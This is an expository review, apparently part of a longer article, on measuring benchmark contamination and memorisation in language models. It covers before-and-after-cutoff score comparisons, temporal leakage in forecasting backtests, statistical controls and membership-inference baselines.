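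*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) is a set of 480 multiple-choice questions about 116 occupations, written from the websites of regulators, licensing boards and professional bodies. Surprisingly, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions whose source was newer than the model's cutoff as on questions with older sources. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.5% on newer sources and 59.6% on older ones. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 2.1 points lower on newer sources.

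The comparison is hard to interpret. The researchers could date only 219 of the 480 questions, reading 86 dates from web addresses and assigning the other 133 a typical date for the website. A source's date is also not the same as the task's date, since a page published in 2025 may restate an exposure limit from decades earlier.

The way the researchers selected questions may also have concealed contamination. They threw out any question that GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all answered correctly, because they considered it too easy. If those models answered some older questions correctly because the answers were in their training text, the filter removed the questions that would have raised scores on older sources. The remaining older questions would then be harder than the newer ones.

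*Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (Noever and McKee, 2026) had by far the largest sample, testing Qwen2.5-14B on all 529,939 clues in an open dataset from 41 seasons of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The model answered 67.0% of all the clues correctly, and 65.0% of the 8,950 broadcast from 2025 onward, after its cutoff. Its accuracy also barely changed across broadcast years from the late 1990s to 2025. If the model depended on having seen particular clues, it should have done better on old ones, which have been online for longer.

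A new *Jeopardy!* clue usually asks about something old, such as a river or a king, so its task date is usually long before the cutoff. The study therefore tests whether the model needs to have seen the clue itself, not how it handles new facts. This model mostly did not need to have seen it. Noever and McKee also report that Claude Opus 4.8 answered 96% of 300 clues from all years and 95% of 300 from 2025 onward. They chose the 2025 date for Qwen2.5 and give no cutoff for Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model that may well have trained on some of the 2025 clues.

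*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on more than 38,000 questions from exams held between 2008 and 2026, and found little evidence of contamination. About a third of the questions come from pharmacy and laboratory exams, for which the collection stops in 2020. That is before the cutoffs of current models, so those exams can't be used to compare scores before and after the cutoff. Medical experts who reviewed models' answers to some of the exam questions rejected 167 of 1,200 items because the question was poor or outdated. A model with current knowledge can lose marks on outdated questions, which lowers its score on old exams and can hide any gain from memorization.

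Changing the question format made much more difference. The researchers made many questions harder, for example by removing the answer options or replacing the right one with "none of the answers is correct". The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, then scored 28.4 points lower on the English exams and 31 points lower on the Polish ones. A benchmark score can therefore greatly overstate a model's medical knowledge even when contamination is slight.

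The table compares the studies that give figures for the two groups.

| Study | Earlier group | Later group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* | 218 kernel bugs | 316 kernel bugs | Gemini 3 Pro, ten attempts: fixes fell 3.3 points, matches 6.8 |
| Yan and colleagues | all 2,756 medical cases | cases after each model's cutoff | 32 of 38 models fell, by 3.99% at most |
| Gong and colleagues | 904 programming tasks | 96 programming tasks | average fall of 3.5 points; single models from −14.7 to +4.2 |
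| Krishnan and colleagues | 216 questions for GPT-5.4 | 3 questions for GPT-5.4 | 14 of 15 models equal or higher; GPT-5.4 up 18.5 points |
| Noever and McKee | all 529,939 quiz clues | 8,950 quiz clues | Qwen2.5-14B fell 2.0 points |

### How few tasks remain after the cutoff

Benchmarks usually contain many more old tasks than new ones, and the newer the model, the fewer tasks remain after its cutoff. The size of the smaller group largely determines how precisely an evaluator can measure the gap. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the 95% margin of error on that share is roughly

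margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Puzzling-Bench has 56 post-cutoff puzzles. If a model solves 28 of them, or 50%, the standard error is √(0.25 / 56) ≈ 0.067, so the 95% margin of error is about 13 points. The model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 63%.

The uncertainty about a gap is slightly larger because it includes the error in both groups:

margin of the gap = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂ )

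Suppose the same model solved 60% of 500 older puzzles. The observed gap is 10 points, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.00048 + 0.00446) ≈ 14 points, so the true score could be from 24 points higher on the old puzzles to 4 points higher on the new ones. Adding more old puzzles would hardly reduce this margin, since they contribute only 0.00048 to the sum. To reduce the margin on the post-cutoff score from 13 points to 3, the evaluator would need over a thousand new puzzles.

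Over ten attempts on Live-kBench, Gemini 3 Pro matched the developers' patch for 72 of 218 earlier bugs and 83 of 316 later ones, a fall of 6.8 points. The same formula gives a 95% interval of about −1 to 15 points for that fall. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* calls the gap significant, but the interval includes zero. On DSEffi-Bench, GPT-5.4's score fell by 7.2 points, with an interval of about −3 to 17. For Qwen2.5-14B on *Jeopardy!*, the interval is about 1 to 3 points, so the fall is small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

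ORQA had only three questions from after GPT-5.4's cutoff. A model that answers 37% of such questions correctly would still get all three right about one time in twenty. Krishnan and colleagues warn that the samples for the newest models are small and plan a larger set of recent questions.

Running each task several times gives a better estimate of how the model does on those tasks, but the evaluator still has only 316 bugs or three questions from which to judge all the others. Adding models has the same limitation, because models tend to fail the same tasks. In ORQA, the right and wrong answers of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean identical patterns. A count such as "32 of 38 models fell" therefore gives much less information than 38 separate experiments would, because most models' scores will fall together if the new cases happen to be a little harder.

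### SWE-bench Verified

Some benchmarks have no tasks from after the cutoff. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects, which OpenAI published in 2024 after programmers had checked them. Each task gives the model a project's code and an issue, which is a user's report of a bug or request for a feature. The model must write a patch that passes the project's tests. The issues date from 2023 or earlier, before the cutoffs of current models, and their fixes are public.

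Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, compared projects instead of dates. They showed models only the text of an issue, without the project's code or file list, and asked which file needed changing. Models named the right file for up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but for at most 53% of tasks from projects outside SWE-bench. In a second test, models wrote the corrected version of a function. Their output overlapped with the developers' wording much more on SWE-bench than on other coding benchmarks.

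These results are suggestive, but a model may also know the projects well for legitimate reasons. SWE-bench draws on some of the most widely used Python projects, such as the web framework Django, and a programmer with years of experience on Django could also often guess the file from a bug's description. Part of the 23-point gap probably reflects that familiarity, and the comparison does not show how much comes from having seen the particular fixes.

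OpenAI published more direct evidence in February 2026, when it announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some of the tasks. It had also audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test may require a function name that isn't in the issue.

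Faulty tests and contamination make each other worse. When a test requires a name that the task doesn't specify, a model that hasn't seen the fix will fail unless it guesses the name, while a model that has seen the fix may already know it. Most of the tasks left for the top models to solve are ones that models often fail, so a few extra points at the top of the leaderboard may come from memory of the fixes. Newer collections make it possible again to split tasks by date. SWE-bench-Live, which keeps adding tasks, had 1,888 in January 2026, of which 801 were from after January 2025, according to *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*.

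### What a gap at the cutoff can show

A before-and-after comparison is most convincing when scores fall sharply and suddenly at the cutoff, as they did in the 2021 Codeforces result. Narayanan and Kapoor compared problems published about a week apart, which is too little time for easy contest problems to become impossible. Using a short period on each side of the cutoff gives the tasks less time to change. But it also leaves fewer tasks, which widens the margin of error, and places both groups in the months when the effective cutoff is most uncertain. A longer period reduces both problems but gives the tasks more time to change.

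The post-cutoff score is also useful on its own. If the dates are right and the model has no search tool, it estimates how well the model does on tasks whose answers it could not have read. For someone choosing a model to fix next month's kernel bugs, Gemini 3 Pro's 72.9% on later bugs is a better guide than its 77.8% on earlier ones, whatever caused the difference.

The cause is much harder to establish, especially for a fall of a few points. Newer tasks may be harder. To enter DSEffi-Bench, a Stack Overflow question needed an accepted answer, at least one vote and 50 views, and recent questions have had less time to collect them. Programmers may also now take their easy questions to a chatbot, so the questions they still post are harder. The model may also know older code better. The kernel's code keeps changing, so a model may know the code around a 2024 bug better than the code around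 a late 2025 one without having seen either patch.

The lack of a gap is just as ambiguous. Contamination may raise the score on old tasks while outdated questions or a selection filter lower it by the same amount. The dates may also be wrong, which puts similar tasks in both groups and shrinks any real difference. Larger samples would narrow the margins of error but would not identify the cause, because memorization, harder tasks and outdated knowledge can all produce the same two scores.

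## Why a gap between old and new tasks does not measure memorisation

A model can score better on older questions than on newer ones without having memorised any answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed this for backtests, in which a model forecasts an event as of a past date although the outcome is already known. They compared older and newer questions as usual, but used only questions whose outcomes came after each model's training cutoff. Four of the five models still did better on the older ones.

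### False alarms on ForecastBench

The questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that gathers new forecasting questions every day and scores the answers once the events have happened. Zhang and Stadie took 1,646 yes-or-no questions that resolved between July 2024 and July 2026 on four sites where people bet on or predict events: Polymarket, Metaculus, Manifold and INFER. For each question they also had the crowd's forecast, the probability that the site's users gave before the event. They scored each model by how far its Brier score improved on the crowd's:

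score = (crowd forecast − outcome)² − (model forecast − outcome)²

If the crowd gives an event a probability of 0.6, the model gives it 0.7 and the event happens, the score is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. Comparing with the crowd removes some of the effect of difficulty, because a surprising outcome makes both forecasts less accurate.

Zhang and Stadie tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax-M3, which have stated cutoffs from September 2024 to January 2026. For each model, they kept only the questions that resolved at least 30 days after its cutoff, which left 332 to 767 questions. They split these at the median resolution date and subtracted the average Brier score on the newer half from the average on the older half. For four models the gap was between 0.044 and 0.061, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. These gaps are large, given that always answering 0.5 gives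 a Brier score of 0.25.

If the stated cutoffs are right, memory of the outcomes cannot explain these gaps. Zhang and Stadie attribute them to the models' knowledge going out of date. The crowd keeps reading the news after a model's training ends. Two months after the cutoff, the model still knows most of what matters to a question, but after eighteen months the crowd knows much more.

The exception, MiniMax-M3, supports this explanation. Its gap was only 0.017, not significantly different from zero. It had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered about five months, too short a time for its knowledge to become very outdated. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to that period, March to July 2026, every gap was between 0.001 and 0.017 and none was significant. The gap for GPT-5.5 fell from 0.061 to 0.008.

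They also take this result as evidence that the developers stated their cutoffs correctly, but the evidence is weak. If a model's training text had actually run to the end of 2025, the model would still not have seen answers to questions from March 2026 onward, so its gap would shrink in the same way in the shared period. Using only questions from each model's release date onward would rule this out.

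### Skill, recency and leakage

Zhang and Stadie divide a backtest score into skill, recency and temporal leakage ("leakage" below). Skill, which the test should measure, is how well the model reasons from evidence to a forecast. Recency is the legitimate knowledge that varies with distance from the cutoff.

Suppose someone asks several models in 2026 to forecast, as of May 2025, whether a central bank will cut interest rates that June. A model with a May 2025 cutoff has the advantage of recency, because its training data includes April's inflation figures. A model with an August 2025 cutoff may have the decision itself in its training data, which is leakage. A model with a 2023 cutoff has neither advantage and must rely on skill and older facts.

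The August model could answer the question correctly without having seen it in training. Mortgage advertisements, market reports and complaints from savers written between the bank's decision and August would reflect that decision, and the model could have learned the outcome from them. Searching the training data for the question's wording would miss these texts.

Comparing scores on tasks from before and after the cutoff cannot separate the effect of recency from that of leakage, because both depend on the same date. The training data contains up-to-date background information for tasks from just before the cutoff and may also contain their answers, but it contains neither for tasks from long after the cutoff.

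### How much leakage the scores allow

Zhang and Stadie express the problem in one equation:

observed loss = honest loss − leakage

The loss, m, is the average Brier score, and the honest loss, m₀, is what the model would have got from legitimate information alone. The two are related by m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g), where L is the reduction in loss from any other information, x is a measure of the question's difficulty, such as the crowd's forecast, and g is the number of days from the cutoff to the question's resolution. For questions that resolved before the cutoff, g is negative.

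The theorem assumes that leakage never makes the average loss worse and that there is no leakage after the cutoff. It assumes nothing about how the honest loss changes over time. After the cutoff, the observed loss is therefore the honest loss. Before the cutoff, the observed loss is the honest loss minus the leakage, and the evaluator knows neither of these. So the average leakage before the cutoff can be anything from zero to one minus the observed loss.

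If a model has an average loss of 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff, leakage could be anywhere between 0 and 0.88, and each row below fits the scores equally well.

| Honest loss | Leakage | Observed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The proof works the same way for any observed loss m. For any number t between 0 and 1, an honest loss of m + t(1 − m) and leakage of t(1 − m) satisfy both assumptions and leave every forecast and outcome unchanged. Asking ten times as many questions would give a more precise estimate of the 0.12, but it would not help the evaluator tell which row is correct.

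The last row is absurd, since an honest loss of 1 means the model is certain and wrong every time. An evaluator could reasonably assume that the model would do at least as well as someone who always answers 0.5, which caps the honest loss at 0.25 and the leakage at 0.13. Even with that assumption, the scores are consistent with both a clean backtest and one in which leakage hid more than half of the model's real error.

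Equal scores before and after the cutoff are just as ambiguous as a gap. If a model has a loss of 0.15 in both periods, there may have been no leakage. But the older questions may also have been harder, with a loss that would have been 0.20 if leakage had not lowered it by 0.05.

Zhang and Stadie conclude that the before-and-after check is uninformative. This is right for gaps of a few hundredths, which recency alone can produce, but too strong for a sudden collapse like GPT-4's on easy Codeforces problems published in September 2021. If we assume that a model's ability to solve easy problems without memorisation does not vanish from one week's problems to the next, we can infer memorisation from that collapse. The theorem shows that some such assumption is always necessary.

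### What partial recall is worth

A model doesn't have to remember an outcome fully to gain from it. Zhang and Stadie model partial recall as a forecast that moves part of the way from the honest forecast to the true outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is the share of the distance that leaked information covers, from 0 (none) to 1 (full recall). The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error. The Brier score squares the error, so the loss becomes (1 − w)² times the honest loss. The gain from leakage is the difference:

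gain = honest loss × (1 − (1 − w)²) = honest loss × w(2 − w)

Suppose the honest forecast is 0.3 and the event happens, so the honest loss is 0.7² = 0.49. With w = 0.5, the forecast moves halfway to 1, to 0.65, and the loss falls to 0.35² = 0.1225. This reduction of 0.3675 is 75% of the 0.49 reduction that full recall would give.

| w | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
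| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.397 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.240 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.020 | 96% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

Even slight evidence of the outcome helps a model a lot. For instance, a model may never have read the result of a court case but may have read about the losing company later selling its headquarters.

The gain from leakage also depends heavily on how wrong the model's forecast would have been without it. If that forecast would have been 0.95 and the event happened, the loss would have been only 0.0025, and full recall could not reduce it by more than that. Leakage improves scores most on questions with surprising outcomes that the training text covered well. Two backtests with the same share of leaked questions can therefore have scores inflated by very different amounts, so an average contamination rate gives little indication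 of how far a score is off.

The formula assumes that leaked information always moves a forecast toward the truth. But text from before the cutoff can mislead, for example when early reports of an election name the wrong winner. The next section describes an experiment with planted leakage, in which the formula fitted most questions but overestimated the gain on the hardest ones.

Changes to a forecast that are unrelated to the outcome cannot improve its score on average. If extra training randomly moves a forecast of 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.26. So evaluators need not worry that noise from extra training will look like leakage.

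On pass-or-fail tasks such as programming problems, the gain from memorisation is proportional to the chance of recall. If a model would solve a problem without recall with probability p, and reproduces a memorised solution with probability w, its chance of success rises by w(1 − p). With p = 0.4 and w = 0.5, the pass rate rises from 0.4 to 0.7, which is half the gain from full recall. Leakage still helps most on problems the model would otherwise fail.

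### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Measuring leakage requires information from outside the backtest, such as the cutoff date. A model's ability without leakage should change gradually from week to week, whereas leakage stops at the cutoff. If the loss jumps up at that date, the size of the jump equals the leakage just before it. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity.

The evaluator takes the questions that resolved within, say, 90 days of the cutoff and fits one line to the losses before it and another to the losses after it. The estimated leakage is the vertical distance between the two lines at the cutoff. For example, if the line for earlier questions ends at 0.14 and the line for later questions starts at 0.17, the estimated leakage is 0.03. The slopes account for the gradual effect of recency.

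Zhang and Stadie tested whether recency alone creates a jump at the cutoff, using simulated forecasters whose skill faded smoothly with distance from it. Without leakage, the estimated jump was 0.000 on average. With leakage added before the cutoff, it was 0.039 at w = 0.3 and 0.065 at w = 0.6. Recency alone did not create a jump as long as its effect was smooth.

A model's knowledge thins out before its cutoff, so leakage fades gradually, and the drop in scores at the cutoff is smaller than the effect of leakage on older tasks. Some questions that resolve just after the cutoff were also practically settled before it, such as an election with decisive polls or a lawsuit after closing arguments. The model does well on these without having seen the outcome, which makes the drop smaller still. The stated cutoff may also be wrong, or cover several stages of training.

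Other problems can make the jump too large. If most of the outcomes in the leaked text were "no", the model may learn to answer "no" more often. This does little harm on older questions that mostly resolved "no", but raises the loss on newer questions with more "yes" outcomes. The jump then reflects worse scores on newer questions as well as better scores on older ones. A sudden change in the questions near the cutoff has a similar effect. Evaluators can check for such a change by running the same test at dates when no model's training ended.

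The method also needs many questions close to the cutoff. A jump must be about 2.8 times its standard error to have an 80% chance of being detected. In Zhang and Stadie's comparison of four recent models, the smallest jump detectable at that rate ranged from 0.053 to 0.111, so a model with no significant jump could still have leakage of a few hundredths.

Finally, a jump at the cutoff does not show how much leakage there was a year earlier. To estimate that, an evaluator has to extend the post-cutoff trend backwards and assume it would have continued. Zhang and Stadie tried this with one GPT-4o version's pass rates on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems. The correction ranged from −0.175 to +0.102 depending on the curve and period they used, so they reported only the jump.

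### Subtracting a clean control model

A second model that has no leakage on the test questions can serve as a control. If both models' performance without leakage would change by the same amount from the older questions to the newer ones, the control's change equals the part of the target model's change that leakage did not cause. This method is called difference-in-differences.

| Average loss | Before the target's cutoff | After it | Change |
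|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Control model | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The control got worse by 0.05 even though it had no leakage on the older questions, so the estimate attributes 0.05 of the target's change to recency and harder questions, and the remaining 0.03 to leakage. Adding that 0.03 to the target's loss on the older questions gives a leakage-adjusted loss of 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15.

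The control can be worse than the target, because a constant difference between the two cancels out, but it has to respond to time in the same way, and a weak model often won't. Suppose the control performs close to guessing, and its loss rises only from 0.24 to 0.25 because it had little useful knowledge to lose. The leakage estimate then more than doubles, to 0.08 − 0.01 = 0.07, even though the target hasn't changed. When Zhang and Stadie replaced GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control for a Qwen model, the estimate rose from 0.020 to 0.055, though neither figure was significantly different from zero.

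A control whose knowledge ages faster than the target's causes the opposite error. If the control's loss rises from 0.17 to 0.26, the estimate is −0.01 and the leakage goes undetected.

It is hard to find a control model that is both free of leakage and similar to the target. A control has no leakage on any of the questions only if its training ended before the earliest of them, so it is usually older and weaker than the target. Its knowledge is also already becoming outdated while the target's is still fresh. A control with a cutoff later than all the questions can be as modern as the target. It may have memorised many of the answers, but its memory should not change abruptly at the target's cutoff. It can therefore help to estimate the jump at that date, but not the leakage over the whole earlier period.

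Evaluators can partly check whether two models age alike by using questions that resolved after both cutoffs. Neither model has any leakage on these, so if they age alike, the target's lead over the control should stay constant. Suppose instead that the lead shrinks by 0.005 a month, and that the questions after the cutoff resolved on average four months later than those before it. If the same drift held throughout, it would add 0.02 to the estimate, two thirds of the 0.03 in the example. The check is partial because nobody can observe how the target would perform without leakage on questions from before its cutoff, which is where the assumption matters. Choosing the control before seeing any estimates, as Zhang and Stadie did, at least prevents an evaluator from picking a control that gives the answer they prefer.

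### Rewording the question

A third approach requires only asking the model more questions. The evaluator puts each question to the model in several wordings and averages the forecasts to reduce the random effect of any particular wording. The evaluator then checks whether the remaining error (outcome minus forecast) rises and falls with the forecast.

Partial recall leaves a recognisable pattern. Suppose the honest forecast for every question is 0.5 and w is 0.5. The model then says 0.75 for every event that happens and 0.25 for every event that does not. Its forecasts are all on the right side, but they are too timid. The errors are +0.25 where the forecast is high and −0.25 where it is low, so the two move together. For an honest, well-calibrated forecaster, one whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, the covariance between forecast and error is zero. With partial recall it is

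covariance = w(1 − w) × average of c(1 − c)

where c is the honest forecast. In the example this is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

The probe can detect leakage but cannot measure how much there is. The covariance is the same at w = 0.25 and w = 0.75, although the model gains 44% of the full benefit at the first value and 94% at the second. With full recall the forecasts have no error, so the covariance is zero and the probe misses the worst leakage. A jump at the cutoff, however, is largest under full recall, which is why Zhang and Stadie suggest using the two tests together.

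Overconfidence also hides the pattern. Language models tend to give forecasts that are too extreme, which makes the covariance negative. The evaluator must first correct the forecasts using questions that are certainly free of leakage, and the result can depend on the correction method. In one of Zhang and Stadie's tests on real questions, the probe gave a significant positive result with one standard method and no significant result with another. They counted this as a failure under a rule they had set in advance, and they treat the probe as a secondary check.

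### When the tasks themselves change

Even a model whose knowledge never went out of date could score differently on old and new tasks, because the tasks can change in difficulty, subject and style. A change in the mix of task types can create a gap by itself. ForecastBench combines questions from prediction markets with questions that software generates from databases, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the results, offers separate scores for each type. Suppose a model always has a loss of 0.10 on database questions and 0.20 on market questions. If 70% of the older questions come from databases but only 30% of the newer ones do, its average loss rises from 0.13 to 0.17, although it does as well as before on both types.

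Evaluators can correct for difficulty if they can estimate it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula that ForecastBench has used:

adjusted Brier score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

For each database question, the difficulty estimate comes from how all the forecasters did on it. If a question has a difficulty of 0.25 and the average difficulty is 0.15, a Brier score of 0.20 becomes 0.10. With the same average, a score of 0.08 on an easy question with a difficulty of 0.05 becomes 0.18.

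ForecastBench needs this correction for difficulty to compare forecasters who answered different questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that its superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while models now answer different ones. The company has an interest in how its forecasters rank, but it is right that such a comparison depends on the difficulty estimates. The correction removes only the difficulty that all forecasters share, so it does not remove the effect of one model's knowledge going out of date faster than another's.

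Fezzi notes in the audit of forecasts about cancer trials that a common way in medicine to check whether difficulty has changed is to give the same trials to a model that cannot memorise. If that model also does worse on the newer trials, they are probably harder.

Old and new text can differ much more than evaluators expect. Some of the best evidence comes from research on membership inference, which tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a given passage was in its training data. To test such a method, researchers need passages that were in the training data and passages that were not. Few developers publish their training data, so researchers often sort passages into these two groups by date.

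*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) applied simple classifiers to eight of these test sets. These "blind" classifiers used only the passages, not a language model, so they could not detect membership. On every test set, they still beat the best published result from a method that did use the model. The table shows five of the eight.

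| Test set | "Seen" text | "Unseen" text | Measure | Best method using the model | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 | event pages from 2023 on | seen passages found, 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | books that GPT-3 had memorised | books first published from 2023 on | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv, all papers | research papers up to the training data's end | papers from March 2023 | seen papers found, 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
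| arXiv, one month | papers from February 2023 | papers from March 2023 | seen papers found, 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Gutenberg | old books added to the site before February 2019 | old books added later | seen books found, 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Das and colleagues first guessed that a WikiMIA passage was "seen" if the latest date it mentioned fell before 2023. This simple rule found 52.3% of the seen passages. They then trained a classifier on which words each passage contained, ignoring word order, and it reached 94.7% on passages held out of training. For the full set of research papers, they guessed that a paper was "seen" if everything it cited came from before 2022.

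Researchers have tried to remove these differences by choosing better matched text, with limited success. One test set uses papers from two consecutive months, which should be nearly identical in style and subject. But Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely as the February ones to contain "GPT-4" or a label from the paper template of a major computer vision conference. OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the conference's submission deadline was 8 March. In the Gutenberg set, both groups contain books published between 1850 and 1910, but the blind classifier could still tell them apart. This was partly because the website had changed the format of the text it adds at the start of each book, including the ending of a link from ".htm" to ".html".

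Most of the blind classifiers learned from labelled examples of seen and unseen passages, an advantage that membership-inference methods often lack. The classifiers' success therefore shows that a method could get the published scores without detecting membership, but it does not prove that membership-inference methods rely on dates. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) acknowledges the problem but still uses WikiMIA and a newer version of it, because few other test sets work for OpenAI's closed models. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) describes the same problem for models that process images, since pictures collected at different times can also look different.

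In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared matched groups of seen and unseen passages, using OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. They took unseen passages from the same sources as the training data and discarded any in which 20% or more of the 13-token sequences also appeared in the training data. Then they selected seen passages with a similar vocabulary and, where the information existed, similar dates and quality. A blind classifier now did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.50. The 15 methods that used the model without labelled examples averaged 0.58, and the best reached 0.68.

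When Shi and colleagues replaced the matched passages with randomly chosen ones from the training data, AUCs changed unpredictably, by up to 0.42. On mathematical web pages, the AUC of a method based on perplexity rose by 0.29, while that of a method that also uses how well the text compresses fell by 0.31. A mismatch between old and new text can therefore hide memorisation or be mistaken for it.

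The matched data still showed clear signs that models had memorised one kind of text. The more effective methods had an average AUC of 0.86 on problems from specially written mathematics datasets and 0.59 on everything else. The number of times each passage occurred in the training data did not explain the difference. Many benchmarks consist of specially written problems like these, so the weak results on ordinary web text do not mean that models forget benchmark questions.

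Das and colleagues recommend comparing any membership test with a strong blind classifier, which has no access to the model, and using models whose developers set aside a random part of the data before training. Evaluators who split a benchmark by date could also train a classifier to tell the old tasks from the new ones by their text alone. If it succeeds, the two groups differ in more than whether the model has seen them. That difference may not affect difficulty, as when a conference label reveals a paper's date but does not make the paper harder to understand. To find out whether it matters, the evaluator has to compare how models without any leakage score on the two groups.

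A control model cancels out changes in the tasks if they affect it and the target model equally. Looking for a jump at the cutoff can account for gradual changes, but not abrupt ones. For example, an evaluator testing a model with a cutoff at the end of February 2023 would have found a jump in the subject matter of research papers within two weeks of that date, whether or not the model had memorised any of them.

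## Experiments that control the questions or the training data

The comparisons so far used existing questions and models, so a fall in scores at the cutoff could have several causes. Researchers can separate some of these causes by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026, a different group from Zhang and Stadie) made two forms of question from the same dated research papers, and scores fell after the cutoff with only one of them.

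### Two kinds of question from the same papers

Zhang and colleagues collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on arXiv from May 2023 to June 2025. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from these papers into questions that have one correct answer and need more than five steps of reasoning. After filtering, 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers remained, spread roughly evenly over the 26 months. The researchers tested eight models on these questions without a search tool. The models, two each from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had training cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025.

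In physics, all eight models did better on questions from after their cutoffs, by 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points. In mathematics, six did better, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.2 points lower and o3-mini 3.5 points lower. Across these 16 comparisons, scores rose by an average of 2.19 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 3.78.

This interval is probably too narrow because it treats the 16 comparisons as independent. All the models answered the same questions, so easier questions in later months would raise all their scores together. Zhang and colleagues suggest that arXiv's rapid growth may have brought in more trivial papers, which would produce easier questions. The average rise was 3.6 points in physics and only 0.8 in mathematics. The results therefore show that scores on these written questions did not generally fall after the cutoff, but they are weak evidence that scores rose.

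For the second kind of question, fill-in-the-blank, o4-mini removed five meaningful terms from each paper's abstract, and the models had to supply them. For example, one paper introduces a mathematical object called the symplectic Schur process. The fill-in-the-blank version leaves out the word "symplectic", while the written version defines several variables and asks for the limit of a determinant.

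| Questions | Models | Change after the cutoff, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions, physics | 8 | +0.4 to +5.9 |
| Written questions, mathematics | 8 | −5.2 to +4.1 |
| Blanks in abstracts from an earlier benchmark | 3 | −5.3 to −3.5 |
| Blanks in abstracts from the new collection | 3 | −2.3 to −0.7 |
| Multiple-choice questions on Wikipedia events | 3 | −7.6 to −1.0 |
| The same Wikipedia questions, reworded | 3 | −5.0 to +2.8 |

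The larger drops on blanks came from abstracts of the papers used in RealMath, an earlier benchmark of questions written from arXiv papers. The new collection allows a closer comparison because the same three models answered both kinds of question about its papers. On papers from after the cutoff, all three did worse on blanks and better on written questions. But the drops on blanks were small. Even if the 2,000 blanks, five from each of 400 papers, were independent and split evenly at the cutoff, the margin of error on the gap between before and after would be about four points.

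Memorisation of the abstracts is the most likely cause of the drop in scores on fill-in-the-blank questions, but the newness of the terms may contribute. A model trained up to 2023 has seen less text about the terms researchers used in 2025, so it would guess them less accurately even if it had memorised no abstracts.

Zhang and colleagues then had o4-mini rewrite 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, on which some models had scored lower on problems published after their cutoffs. The rewritten problems had new names, settings and test values but the same solution method. For instance, a problem about round brackets became one about square brackets. On these versions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear fall after the cutoff. The DeepSeek coding model that had declined in the original study was no longer available, so they could not test whether rewriting would have removed its decline too.

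The results on Wikipedia were mixed. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions about dated news events, then had o4-mini reword each question without changing the answer options. With the reworded questions, the drop after the cutoff shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 7.6 to 5.0 for GPT-4o mini, while GPT-4 went from a drop of 1.0 points to a rise of 2.8. A model cannot learn about an event from a reworded question, so rewording should not close a gap caused by missing knowledge. GPT-4o mini's remaining gap fits this, but the other changes are small enough to be chance.

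### Tracing an answer to a training document

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a link between each question and the paper it came from, using influence functions. An influence function estimates how much the probability of a model's answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more in training:

influence of document z ≈ −∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here f is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer, and L(z) is the model's error in predicting the document. The gradient, ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes as each parameter increases. Training on a document moves the parameters in the direction that reduces L(z), hence the minus sign. The matrix G adjusts for how sharply the error curves in each direction, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable.

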